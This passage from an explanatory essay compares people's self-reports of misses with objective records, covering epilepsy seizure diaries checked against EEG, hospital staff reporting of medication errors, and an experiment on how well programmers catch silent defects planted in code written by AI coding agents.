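Chapman and Underwood had no record of the near-accidents that drivers failed to notice. An EEG can provide such a record for epilepsy, because a seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain, which an EEG can detect whether or not the patient is aware of it. Doctors commonly ask patients to keep a diary of their seizures, so researchers can compare the diary with an EEG recorded over the same days.

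This is an unusually clean test of people's reports. Patients know in advance what to record, unlike the people who watched the basketball video. They also have a strong motive to report seizures, because doctors use the diary to choose drugs and doses. Some have a reason to hide seizures, since the count can also determine whether they may drive, but hiding one achieves little while an EEG is running.

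The comparison with overseers has a serious weakness, because a seizure can itself remove awareness and memory, whereas an overseer who misses a warning is normally awake and attending to something else. Patients' miss rates therefore cannot be applied to overseers. How patients respond to reminders and how much they differ from one another are more useful.

### A daily reminder

Hoppe, Poepel and Elger (2007), in *Epilepsy: Accuracy of Patient Seizure Counts*, studied 91 adults with focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain. All were in hospital under video and EEG monitoring. Staff asked every patient at the start to document their seizures, and reminded a randomly chosen group every day. The monitoring recorded 582 seizures, and patients failed to document 55.5% of them.

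| Seizures | Not documented | Share documented by the median patient |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.5% | 33.3% |
| Simple partial (patient stays aware) | 26.2% | 66.7% |
| Complex partial (awareness is impaired) | 73.2% | 0% |
| Secondarily generalised tonic-clonic (spreads and causes convulsions) | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| During sleep | 85.8% | |
| While awake | 32.0% | |

The median of 0% means that at least half of the patients who had complex partial seizures documented none of them. The last two rows imply that about 44% of all seizures happened during sleep.

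The daily reminder had no detectable effect on how many seizures patients documented. In an earlier conference report on the trial, *How Reliable Is Seizure Documentation of Patients with Epilepsy?* (Poepel, Hoppe and colleagues, 2006), reminded patients documented somewhat more, but the difference was not significant, so a small benefit remains possible. The share of seizures each patient documented plausibly had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, given that 41 of the 95 patients in the earlier report documented none. With that much variation, a trial of this size would probably have detected an improvement of 24 points but would usually have missed one of 10.

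Hoppe and colleagues conclude that patients fail to record seizures because they do not realise afterwards that they have had one. If so, trying harder to keep records would help little. For example, a patient who has 100 seizures, recognises 40 and writes down 90% of those will make 36 entries. Reminders that got her to record every seizure she recognised would raise this to 40, but the other 60 would still be missing.

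But unawareness may not explain every omission. Patients stay aware during simple partial seizures, yet they left out about a quarter of them. They may have forgotten some, as drivers forget near-accidents, or thought them too minor to write down. A reminder should help with both problems, but every patient had already been asked once to keep a diary, so the trial only compared repeated requests with a single one.

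Urging overseers to report their misses would face the same limit for an employer, but it could help a lot where people recognise most of their misses and don't report them.

It is also hard to predict who will report badly. Poepel and colleagues found that patients with incomplete diaries had less education and scored lower on a verbal learning test. In the 2007 paper, however, cognitive performance had no effect on how fully patients documented their seizures. Patients whose seizures arose on the left side of the brain did document fewer of them.

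### Fifteen months with an implant

Patients may report seizures differently at home than in hospital, where they have staff around them and little to do. Viana, Duun-Henriksen and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world epilepsy monitoring with ultra-long-term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, followed 10 adults for up to 15 months or more. Each had a small EEG device under the scalp and kept a diary on a phone app. The devices recorded for a median of 18.8 hours a day and captured 754 seizures. The researchers counted a diary entry as correct if the EEG showed a seizure within two hours of it.

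| | Seizure on the EEG | No seizure on the EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Diary entry | 366 | 140 |
| No diary entry | 388 | |

Patients therefore reported 49% of their recorded seizures. Medical researchers call this figure the diary's sensitivity, but in signal detection theory it is a hit rate. The diary's precision, the share of entries that matched a seizure, was 72%. The last cell is empty because nobody can count the times a patient had no seizure and reported none, so d′ cannot be calculated.

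A measure called the F1 score combines the two percentages:

F1 = 2 × hit rate × precision / (hit rate + precision)

A diary that matches the EEG perfectly scores 1. The score for all the patients together was .58, but individual scores ranged from .06 to .97 (the paper also gives .98). The lowest score is doubtful, because Viana and colleagues attribute it to a patient with no recorded seizures, whose diary should have scored 0. The differences are large even without that patient, since the middle half of the scores ranged from .40 to .68.

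The patient with the best diary had 54 recorded seizures in 538 days. All of this patient's known seizure types impair awareness, so seizure type alone does not determine how well a person will report. The seizures tended to come in the early evening and at fairly regular intervals, which may have made them easier for the patient or someone else in the house to notice.

Another patient's diary suggested that seizures followed a strong daily rhythm, but the EEG showed no significant one. The diary was misleading because the patient left out many seizures at night. Patients also often recorded a cluster of seizures as one. A doctor who used such diaries to time medication could give it at the wrong hours, even if someone had corrected the total number of seizures.

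Viana and colleagues suggest that patients may leave a seizure out of the diary because they did not perceive it, forgot it, or were too confused afterwards to write it down, and that people who have a great many seizures may lose interest in recording them. The EEG does not show which of these reasons explains a missing entry.

A study of a different implant found a similar share of seizures missing from patients' diaries. Ganguly, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and signal quality of the Minder® implantable continuous EEG monitoring® system*, compared the implant with ordinary scalp electrodes during week-long sessions. They identified 26 seizures in eight patients, and 14 had no diary entry. With so few seizures, the true share could easily be a third or nearly three-quarters. Software had flagged the unreported ones for experts to confirm, so a seizure that both the software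 and the patient missed might not be among the 26.

Patients and their carers often fail to report even convulsions. In a tonic-clonic seizure the body stiffens and then jerks, and doctors commonly assume that patients or their families will know about it. *Tonic–clonic seizures captured during ambulatory video-EEG are frequently unreported* (Nurse, French and colleagues, 2026) examined 130 people who had such seizures during monitoring at home. By coincidence, they too had 754 seizures in total. Patients and carers failed to report 340 of them (45%), even though technologists asked again about missing events when patients returned the equipment.

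The average combines three very different groups. All convulsions were reported for 69 of the 130 people, some for 41 and none for 20. In the last two groups, 18 people had made no diary entries, so some of them may not have kept a diary. Here too, more convulsions went unreported during sleep (55%) than while the person was awake (36%).

Employees of the implant makers co-wrote both implant papers, and those companies benefit if diaries look unreliable. But Hoppe and colleagues found that much the same share of seizures went unreported under ordinary hospital monitoring. *Cyclical underreporting of seizures in patient-based seizure documentation* (Schulze-Bonhage, Richardson and colleagues, 2023), a larger hospital study, found that a far higher share went unreported. Its 2,003 patients had reported only 24.1% of more than 29,000 seizures.

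### Seizures that the EEG did not show

Patients also report seizures they did not have. Pizarro, O'Sullivan and Walker (2023), in *How accurately do adult patients report their absence seizures?*, studied 42 adults with absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness. The patients reported 759 absences, with relatives and carers reporting for those who could not keep a diary. Only 24% of the reports coincided with a seizure on the EEG.

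The researchers also had video of 22 of the patients, so they could look for absences that nobody had reported. Ten of these patients over-reported, nine under-reported, one did both and two were accurate. As a group, they reported 26% of their recorded absences (the paper gives the total as 423 in one place and 473 in another).

Pizarro and colleagues suggest that personality may play a part. Some people may be too alert to possible seizures, which would give them a liberal response bias, while others may not be alert enough, which would give them a conservative one.

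However, the comparison itself creates part of the split between over-reporters and under-reporters. Four patients had absences on the EEG but reported none, so they could not have over-reported, and a patient who has no absences during the monitoring cannot under-report. The result is better evidence that accurate reporters are rare than that people fall into two personality types.

Studies of other patients are consistent with a trade-off between missing seizures and reporting false ones. *Seizure reporting in older patients with developmental and epileptic encephalopathies* covers 108 recordings of people with severe epilepsies. Many diaries included every recorded seizure or contained no false reports, but few did both.

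One person can also both miss seizures and report ones that didn't happen within a few days. *Early detection of antiseizure medication inefficacy using an implantable continuous EEG system* describes a 49-year-old woman who had 14 seizures during video monitoring. She reported four of them, along with four events that appeared on neither the video nor the EEG. She therefore reported only 29% of her seizures, although her total of eight reports was 57% of the true count.

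The largest set of false reports comes from home monitoring in Australia. *When seizure counts are not seizures* (Cook, Richardson and Schulze-Bonhage, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hannon and colleagues and gives a breakdown of events, which suggests that about 71% of the reports had no counterpart on the video or EEG and only 12% were confirmed seizures. The paper itself puts these figures at 58% and 27% of reported events, but those percentages are shares of 21,024 events, including 3,682 seizures that nobody reported. Doctors often order such monitoring to find out whether somebody has epilepsy, so people with an established diagnosis may make fewer false reports.

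An EEG can miss seizures too. The implant in the 15-month study had two channels on one side of the head and could miss seizures that were distant or on the other side. The unmatched diary entries partly fit this explanation. The EEG showed no seizure for 40% of the entries that patients described as leaving them aware and 15% of those that impaired awareness, but it matched all nine convulsions. Seizures that leave a person aware are hard to detect even with a full set of scalp electrodes, so some of the 140 "false" entries were probably real.

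Conversely, an EEG may show a seizure that the patient could not have noticed, which doctors call subclinical. Baud, Schindler and Rao (2020), in *Under-sampling in epilepsy*, point out that the word lumps together seizures that the patient did not notice, did not remember or did not visibly show, and they doubt that truly subclinical seizures exist. Pizarro and colleagues avoided this problem by counting an absence seizure as missed only if the video showed a change in behaviour. Patients still failed to report about three-quarters of these seizures.

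A better diary may reduce false reports without reducing misses. Zabler, Swinnen and colleagues (2024), in *High precision in epileptic seizure self-reporting with an app diary*, let patients in two hospital monitoring units choose between an app and a paper diary. Precision, the share of reported seizures that were real, was 85.7% with the app and 66.9% on paper, but the two groups reported a similar share of their seizures. Because patients chose for themselves, those who used the app may have been more careful to begin with.

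### Two patients with the same diary

A doctor might try to correct for seizures missing from a diary by multiplying the number of entries by a fixed factor. Patients in the 15-month study had 754 seizures and made 506 diary entries, or about 1.5 seizures per entry. The table applies that factor to two invented patients who each record 10 seizures in a month.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
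| Diary entries | 10 | 10 |
| Entries that were real seizures | 10 | 3 |
| False entries | 0 | 7 |
| Seizures missed | 30 | 1 |
| True number of seizures | 40 | 4 |
| Estimate (entries × 1.5) | 15 | 15 |

The estimate is far too low for A and far too high for B. A doctor who relied on it might leave A undertreated and give B a stronger drug that she doesn't need. To get the right answer from a diary, the doctor would need to know each patient's own precision and hit rate:

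true seizures = diary entries × precision / hit rate

This gives 10 × 1 / 0.25 = 40 seizures for A and 10 × 0.3 / 0.75 = 4 for B. But both percentages come from an EEG, and monitoring a patient long enough to establish them already provides a seizure count for that period.

A multiplier can't correct an empty diary, because the result is still zero, and empty diaries aren't rare. Brinkmann, Karoly and colleagues (2021), in *Seizure Diaries and Forecasting With Wearables*, describe a study of electrodes implanted inside the skull in which some people reported no seizures in months when the device recorded hundreds. Cook and colleagues begin their commentary with a patient who says her seizures have stopped since a change of medication and asks whether she can drive again. Her diary would be empty whether she had stopped having seizures or had only stopped noticing them.

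A multiplier worked out for one patient during a week of monitoring would still fail if that patient's accuracy changed later. Suppose patient A's 10 recorded seizures all happen by day and the 30 missing ones at night. If a new drug stops only the daytime seizures, her diary will show no seizures, although she still has 30 a month. Drugs might also affect reporting directly. Pizarro and colleagues found more under-reporting among people who took zonisamide or valproate, and suggest that these drugs may impair attention, though their study was small and exploratory.

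Hoppe and colleagues accept that drug trials can use diaries if patients' accuracy stays constant, and they want researchers to check this by monitoring some participants with EEG. If patients always report 40% of their seizures and make no false reports, a drug that halves the seizures will also halve the diary count.

Viana, McWilliam and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Antiseizure Medication Change Using Ultra Long-Term Electroencephalogram*, compared diaries with implanted EEG before and after 160 changes of medication. The EEG recorded 9,190 seizures in 65 patients, who made 4,850 diary entries. In 36% to 50% of cases, depending on the length of time compared and whether the dose went up or down, the diary and the EEG disagreed about whether seizures had become more frequent, less frequent or neither. Some disagreements were trivial, because a difference of a single seizure counted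 as a change. However, the two counts were only weakly to moderately correlated over time within individual patients, which makes it unlikely that each patient's EEG count is a fixed multiple of their diary count.

Diaries did better on group averages. The estimated effect of a change in medication was somewhat larger when measured by EEG than by diary, but the difference was not significant. Like the drivers' accident surveys, a diary may therefore be good enough for comparing groups but a poor basis for deciding one patient's dose.

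Some older studies concluded that seizure diaries are reliable. *Current norms and practices in using a seizure diary for managing epilepsy* (Egenasi, Moodley and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including one from the 1980s or 1990 that compared 32 people's estimates across time, methods and observers. Such agreement shows only that the estimates are consistent, and a patient who sleeps through all her night-time seizures can consistently undercount them.

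Patients seem to know that their diaries are incomplete. Egenasi and colleagues cite a German survey of 170 people who appeared to be aware of under-reporting, and Brinkmann and colleagues mention telephone interviews in which participants in drug trials acknowledged it. The proofreader also knows that she misses errors, but she learned her error rate from years of corrections. A patient whose diary nobody has compared with an EEG has had no such feedback, so she may be right that she misses some seizures but not know whether she misses one in ten or nine in ten.

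## Hospital staff reporting medication errors

Patients probably leave most seizures out of their diaries because they don't know they had them. A nurse may also fail to report a medication error because she doesn't know about it, but she may instead fear blame, lack time or think it too small to mention. Hospitals ask staff to file an incident report when something goes wrong, and researchers have repeatedly compared these reports with other evidence about the same doses or patients.

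Hospital staff are supposed to report medication errors that were caught as well as those that were missed. For example, if a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose, a pharmacist may correct it, or the pharmacist and the nurse may both miss it, so the patient gets the dose. An unreported error may therefore be one that somebody caught.

### Three checks on the same doses

Flynn and colleagues compared three ways of finding errors at 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities in 2002. *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities*, a companion study by Barker, Flynn and colleagues (2002), describes how the observation worked. Observers watched nurses on units that gave a lot of medication, aiming to see 50 doses per unit over one to four days. They compared each dose with the doctor's order and counted any difference as an error, including doses given at the wrong time or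 not at all. A research pharmacist then verified the errors.

In the comparison of methods, the pharmacist's independent check established that there were 457 errors in 2,556 doses. *Detecting Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (Mulac and Granås, 2022) gives the number of errors each method found.

| Method | Errors found | Share of the 457 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | 300 | 66% |
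| Chart review | 17 | 3.7% |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0.2% |

Incident reports recorded only one error in 2,556 doses, although more than one dose in six was wrong. Chart review did little better. Nurses fill in the charts themselves, and a nurse who unknowingly gives the wrong dose will normally write down the right one, so the chart is not an independent record of such errors.

The observers also missed a third of the errors. Observation is expensive, and Mulac and Granås warn that people change their behaviour when somebody is watching.

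Many of the unreported errors were minor. In the companion study, 43% of errors were doses given at the wrong time, and a panel of physicians judged only 7% of all errors potentially harmful. Nurses may know that a dose is late. The National Academies' *Medication Errors* points out that a typical medication round in long-term care takes more than two hours, so a nurse cannot give every drug within an hour of its scheduled time. But if the same 7% rate applied to Flynn's 457 errors, about 32 were potentially harmful, and staff filed only one report of any kind.

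The facilities that took part may also have been better than average. Another 26 declined, and according to the National Academies, many of those that gave a reason were worried about poor scores.

### Harm and near misses

Jha and colleagues (1998) looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by medication, on nine hospital wards over eight months. Reviewers read patients' charts, and a computer program searched hospital data for signs of harm. Such programs flag signs such as an abnormal laboratory result or an order for an antidote, and a person then checks each case. The researchers also asked nurses and pharmacists, in confidence, whether they had any events to report. Mulac and Granås give separate figures for events that harmed a patient and for potential events, in which an error could have caused harm but did not.

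| | Events found by any method | Chart review | Computer | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient harmed | 617 | 398 (65%) | 275 (45%) | 23 (4%) |
| Harm possible but avoided | 86 | 23 (27%) | 2 (2%) | 61 (71%) |

Staff reported very few of the harmful events but most of the near misses. A near miss often leaves no symptom or abnormal blood test for a reviewer or a program to find, so the people who were there may be the only ones who know about it. Harm can develop hours after a dose, when the nurse who gave it has gone home.

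Many of the 617 events were side effects of drugs that patients had received correctly, so the 4% also doesn't measure how often staff reported errors. Chart review found 109 preventable events and staff reported nine, so the gap remains large when those side effects are excluded.

*Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* (Meyer-Massetti, Cheng and colleagues, 2011) examined 28 comparisons of this kind. Direct observation found the most problems and incident reports the fewest, although the reports were best at capturing severe ones. The ranking varies between hospitals. Mulac and Granås include one study in which staff reports identified about two-thirds of 1,539 adverse drug events, far more than chart review during ward rounds.

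The methods also find largely different events. In Jha's study, chart review and the computer had only 12% of the 617 events in common. The near misses found by each method add up to the total of 86, so no near miss was found by more than one method. *Monitoring Patient Safety Problems* (2013), a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a government study of 120 events that physicians had confirmed in hospital patients. Nurses reviewing records found 93 of them, and incident reports included eight. Fifty-five of the events were each found by only one of the five methods tested, so a hospital that dropped any of the more productive methods would have missed some events.

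### Errors that staff noticed and did not report

Two Australian studies searched patients' records for evidence that staff had detected a prescribing error, then checked whether anyone had reported it. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) audited 3,291 records at two Sydney hospitals. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) audited 7,785 records at two children's hospitals. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

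| Prescribing errors | Westbrook: clinically important | Li: potentially serious | Li: patient harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by auditors | 539 | 2,224 | 40 |
| Detected by staff | 118 (22%) | 580 (26%) | 7 (18%) |
| Reported | 7 (1.3%) | 25 (1.1%) | 4 (10%) |
| Reported, as a share of those detected | 6% | 4% | 57% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that staff fail to detect errors, but their figures for potentially serious errors suggest that failing to report detected errors reduced the number of reports even more. If staff had reported every such error they detected, the hospitals would have received 580 reports instead of 25. If staff had detected every such error but still reported only 4% of them, there would have been about 96 reports. Reporting every detected error would still have left out the 1,644 errors (74%) that staff did not detect.

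For errors that harmed a patient, detection seems to have been a bigger obstacle than reporting. If staff had reported every error they detected, the number of reports would have risen from four to seven, whereas if they had detected all 40 errors and reported the same share, it would have risen to about 23. This comparison is uncertain because four reports out of seven detected errors is compatible with a true reporting rate from 18% to 90%.

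Both studies probably overestimate how many errors staff failed to notice. In a summary for ISQua, an international society for quality in health care, Westbrook's team acknowledges that staff may have detected some errors without noting them in the record. If so, staff noticed more errors than the table shows and reported a smaller share of those they noticed. Staff may leave an error unreported without meaning to conceal it. For example, a pharmacist who has corrected a prescription may consider the matter closed, or may intend to report the error but forget.

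In two studies, observers watched nurses give drugs, and nobody reported any of the errors the observers saw. Westbrook and colleagues found errors in 2,043 of 7,451 administrations. In children's hospitals, Li and colleagues recorded 2,883 errors, 144 of which harmed a patient. Since none of those 2,883 errors was reported, the true reporting rate in the children's hospitals was probably below about one in a thousand.

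The ISQua summary suggests that errors in giving a drug are hard to identify once the patient has had it. A wrong prescription stays in the record, where a colleague may spot it the next day, but if a nurse gives a wrong injection and charts it as correct, the record doesn't show the error. The lack of reports therefore cannot show how many of these errors the nurses noticed.

Staff were more likely to report serious errors, just as drivers were more likely to remember serious near-accidents. Potentially serious errors made up 20% of the prescribing errors in Li's audit but 69% (25 of 36) of those that staff reported.

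The number of reports could also mislead anyone comparing hospitals. Of the two hospitals Westbrook studied, the one with more incident reports had fewer errors at audit. Two hospitals are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that the problem illustrated by the two invented wards can occur in practice.

### Why staff say they do not report

The National Academies attribute low reporting rates partly to time pressure, fear of punishment and seeing no benefit in reporting. AHRQ adds worries about lawsuits and reputation, and mistaken ideas about what counts as patient harm.

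Surveying hospital staff about why they don't report medication errors will make fear and workload look like a larger part of the problem than they are, because a nurse can't explain why she didn't report an error she never noticed.

Some cases are harder to classify because the person noticed something but did not see it as an error or as harm. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated in 2012 that hospital incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Hospital administrators judged that staff had not perceived another 61% of the events as reportable, and that the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

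Relias Media's *The OIG on incident reporting beyond the headlines* gives some of the reasons behind the larger figure. Staff saw no error behind the harm, they thought the harm was minor, or the event was not on the hospital's list of reportable events. Each reason accounted for roughly a tenth of the events.

These are administrators' opinions about what their staff were thinking, and administrators may be reluctant to say that staff were afraid to tell them about errors. It is still plausible that staff didn't think the events were reportable, since some of the laboratory observers may have said "no" for a similar reason. If so, a clearer list of what to report would help with events that staff notice and dismiss.

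In a 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general traced known harm events through hospitals' own systems. In 46% of the cases that hospitals failed to capture, staff had not considered the event to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. The share of events captured rose from 14% to about half, but the follow-up also counted events that hospitals found without staff reports, so the rise doesn't mean that staff had become more willing to report. Hospitals captured events mostly through medical record reviews and real-time monitoring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

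### An observer the staff did not know about

An observer could record an error, and someone else could ask the nurse in private soon afterwards whether she had noticed anything wrong. This would directly separate errors that nurses did not notice from those they noticed but did not report. *Reporting of unintended events in an intensive care unit* (Capuzzo, Nawfal and colleagues, 2005) came close to this by comparing staff reports with those of a covert observer in two four-bed Italian units, but it did not question staff about individual events.

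The researchers had made reporting as easy and safe as they could. Staff helped to design the form, could fill it in anonymously and knew they would not be punished for what they reported. The director encouraged reports on ward rounds and discussed the more important ones with staff every week. On weekday mornings during the second fortnight, a trainee doctor in each unit filled in the same forms in a separate room. Staff believed the trainees were collecting data for a different study.

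The observers recorded 34 events that had reduced or could have reduced a patient's safety margin. Staff reported 13 of these (38%) and no others. The share reported varied by type of event.

| Type of event | Recorded by observers | Reported by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Airway or ventilator | 13 | 2 |
| Patient management | 12 | 6 |
| Medication | 5 | 3 |
| Catheter, drain or probe | 3 | 1 |
| Unit management | 1 | 1 |

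Eleven of the 34 events were alarms that somebody had switched off. Capuzzo and colleagues write that staff were surprisingly unaware of this kind of problem. But whoever switched off an alarm presumably knew it at the time, and may have forgotten to turn it back on or thought switching it off was too ordinary to report. Asking staff privately at the end of the shift whether they had turned off any alarms could have distinguished between these explanations.

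### Protection from blame

The 38% in Capuzzo's units is far higher than the share of errors that staff reported in the Australian hospitals. Staff feeling safe may explain part of the difference, but the comparison isn't fair because the Italian units were small and closely staffed, the study lasted four weeks, and the researchers counted different kinds of event. The study also had no similar unit with an ordinary reporting scheme, so we can't tell how much the protection or the encouragement helped.

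The National Academies conclude that hospitals have improved reporting by making it non-punitive, but that the reports still vastly underestimate the number of errors. When Jha's researchers asked staff for confidential reports, they heard about only 4% of the harmful events.

Staff may not believe a promise that they won't be punished for reporting errors. Grasso and colleagues (2003), in *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*, studied a state psychiatric hospital in Maine that encouraged all clinical staff to report errors. Reviewers found 2,194 errors, almost all in the records of 31 patients, while staff reported nine. The reviewers used a broad definition that included doses given but not documented, so the ratio of 244 to 1 exaggerates how much danger went unreported. Nurses still feared punishment, and the researchers had to reassure them that no individual would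 suffer for errors the review found.

Encouraging staff to report errors may matter more than letting them report anonymously. Physicians filed 56 of the 67 staff reports in the Italian units, although nurses file about half or more in some other intensive care units. Capuzzo and colleagues suggest that physicians report more when somebody makes it easy for them, and possibly when the reports are not anonymous. An investigator also can't go back to the writer of an anonymous report and ask what happened.

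Even in aviation, analysts generally cannot identify trends from reports to the national confidential scheme, and promising to protect people who report errors cannot reveal errors that nobody noticed.

### What incident reports are good for

Staff reported the only serious event in Capuzzo's study. A patient had low potassium, and a doctor prescribed potassium chloride to be added to the infusion bag. The nurse injected it into the bag without stopping the pump. Within a minute the patient became agitated, then lost consciousness as his heart went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which it can't pump blood. Staff restored a normal rhythm with a defibrillator in less than 30 seconds, and the patient suffered no lasting harm.

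A computer program might have detected the fibrillation, but it would not have recorded that the pump was running when the nurse injected the drug. The unit needed that detail to prevent it happening again. The observers recorded no serious events, which is unsurprising because they worked only on weekday mornings for two weeks. Staff are on the ward day and night, so they are much more likely to be present when something rare happens.

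Staff reports can also reveal problems that nobody has thought to look for. AHRQ describes a comparison by Ferranti and colleagues in which computer surveillance found 710 adverse drug events and staff voluntarily reported 205, with 40 in common. Most of the events the computer found involved low blood sugar, which is easy to define in a rule. The largest category of staff reports was a miscellaneous one. Hospitals can use such reports to write new rules for the computer, which can then count the events more consistently than staff do.

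In another hospital that AHRQ describes, reports pointed to mislabelled specimens and other patient identification errors, while executives walking round the wards heard more about faulty equipment. Malpractice claims more often concerned clinical judgment. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* cites a similar finding that events in patients' records more often involved physicians' care than did the events staff reported. A hospital that relied on one source could mistake the problems most easily found that way for its main safety problems.

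Reports also include the reporter's view of what caused an error. Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman (2020), in *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, collected 775 reports from Swedish hospitals and analysed the perceived causes in 128 of them. Reporters most often blamed shortcomings in knowledge, skills and abilities. Such explanations need checking, because a person who made or discovered an error may not know about a confusing label or a change in the pharmacy's procedure that contributed to it.

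Staff may also talk more freely about errors in general than about their own. For *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, researchers interviewed hospital staff about the benefits and drawbacks of their prescribing system. Staff described errors that "could" or "might" happen, and near misses by other people. The interviews revealed the same types of error as a more expensive review of records, but not how often each type occurred.

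## Programmers supervising AI agents

Researchers who study programmers can plant a fault in code written by an AI agent, so they know what there was to find. They can also log every check a programmer makes and ask how confident she is in her review before telling her whether she missed the fault. Hospital researchers have to search for errors before they can ask whether staff noticed them, and their searches miss some.

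A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, edits the program's files, runs tests and returns the finished work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise such agents. The developers described at least four kinds of work: setting controls before the agent starts, planning with it, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. They said agent-written code was hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

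Relying on tests could affect what developers say about the faults they miss. A developer who trusts the tests will be as confident in faulty code that passes as in correct code that passes. Interviews show how developers think they work, but measuring how many faults they miss requires an experiment.

### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

*Looks Fine to Me* describes such a test with 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two and failed visibly in the other two.

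Participants could hand over their work only after it passed automatic checks whose contents they could not see. Both correct code and code with a silent defect passed. Code with a visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained what was wrong. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

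One task was to add up each member's approved charges and subtract any refunds. In the silent-defect version, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In another task, the code merged overlapping classes in the same room, but it also wrongly merged classes that only followed one another.

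The researchers measured oversight in three ways. For perceived oversight, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Behavioural oversight was what they did, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running their own examples. Effective oversight was whether they fixed the planted defect. Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more.

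Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable record, or 39%. The rate ranged from one in 12 for the classes to nine in 12 for the refunds, so the average depends as much on the choice of defects as on the programmers. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

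### Where the checks fell short

The researchers coded participants' messages and test runs and combined them with the automatic logs to trace how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| How far the participant got | Attempts | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | 0 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 | 0 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 | 0 |
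| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 | 0 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | 0 |
| Recognised the defect and fixed it | 26 | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by another route | 2 | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did something beyond the required checks, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. Some checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to look for. One participant asked the agent to take care of unusual cases. Another had the agent write the tests and then ran them. Tests written by an agent can be useful, but only if the programmer knows what they leave out.

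In 39 of the 43 failures, the participant never recognised the defect, so these are misses in the sense used for other overseers. In the other four, the participant recognised the defect but did not repair it successfully. If the researchers had asked participants to list the defects remaining in their code, honest answers could have included at most four of the 43, and perhaps none, because those four participants may have believed their repairs had worked.

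In five misses, the participant had already produced evidence of the defect. An audit log would show that the wrong total had appeared on the screen, but the programmer could still honestly say she had noticed nothing wrong.

The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They added their own checks equally often in both rounds, but more of these checks exposed the defect in the second. Participants recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 attempts where a check exposed it, up from 11 of 15 in the first round. Only the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant. Everybody received feedback between the rounds, so the effects of feedback and practice cannot be separated.

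Visible failures may have briefly made participants more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

### Confidence in faulty code

Participants rated their confidence in the code they handed over in all 43 failures, and 34 of those ratings (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. Across both rounds, average confidence was 4.25 when participants had fixed the silent defect and 4.05 when they had not.

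An auditor who rechecked only the tasks rated 3 or lower would have found nine of the 43 failures. Rechecking a random 21% of the tasks would also have found about nine, so using the ratings would have saved work only if participants rated fewer than 21% of all tasks that low. The saving would probably have been small, because the two averages were close.

Participants' confidence ratings also didn't indicate which defects were hard to find. The average rating was 4.08 for both the classes task, where one in 12 participants fixed the defect, and an attendance task, where three in 12 did. It was lower, at 3.83, for a task about merging tags, where half of them fixed the defect.

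Feedback didn't measurably improve calibration. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks was 4.17 before participants saw their results and 4.09 afterwards, and it remained high whether or not they had fixed the defect. Their average confidence did become more justified, because they fixed nearly twice as many defects in the second round. But an auditor still couldn't have used the ratings to identify the faulty code. Each round had only 35 or 36 silent-defect attempts, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

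Some participants did change how they worked. In the closing interview, one said they had expected to pass all of the first three tasks but failed one, so they checked more thoroughly in the second round. Caputo and Dunning's students lowered their ratings of a finished task after seeing what they had missed, but the programmers were rating new tasks and may have felt that their extra checking justified the same confidence as before.

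### How thoroughly people thought they had checked

The thoroughness ratings were more informative. Participants gave an average of 4.14 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Ten of them gave that task the higher rating, four rated both tasks equally and one gave it the lower rating. (The paper does not account for the sixteenth.)

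The rating was useful only when compared with the same person's usual rating. Participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent more time or run the code more often than they usually did. But people who generally gave high ratings did not spend significantly more time or run the code significantly more often than people who gave low ones. If one programmer usually rates her checking 5 and another usually rates hers 3, a rating of 4 suggests that the first checked less than usual and the second checked more. An auditor would need several past ratings from each overseer to interpret a new one.

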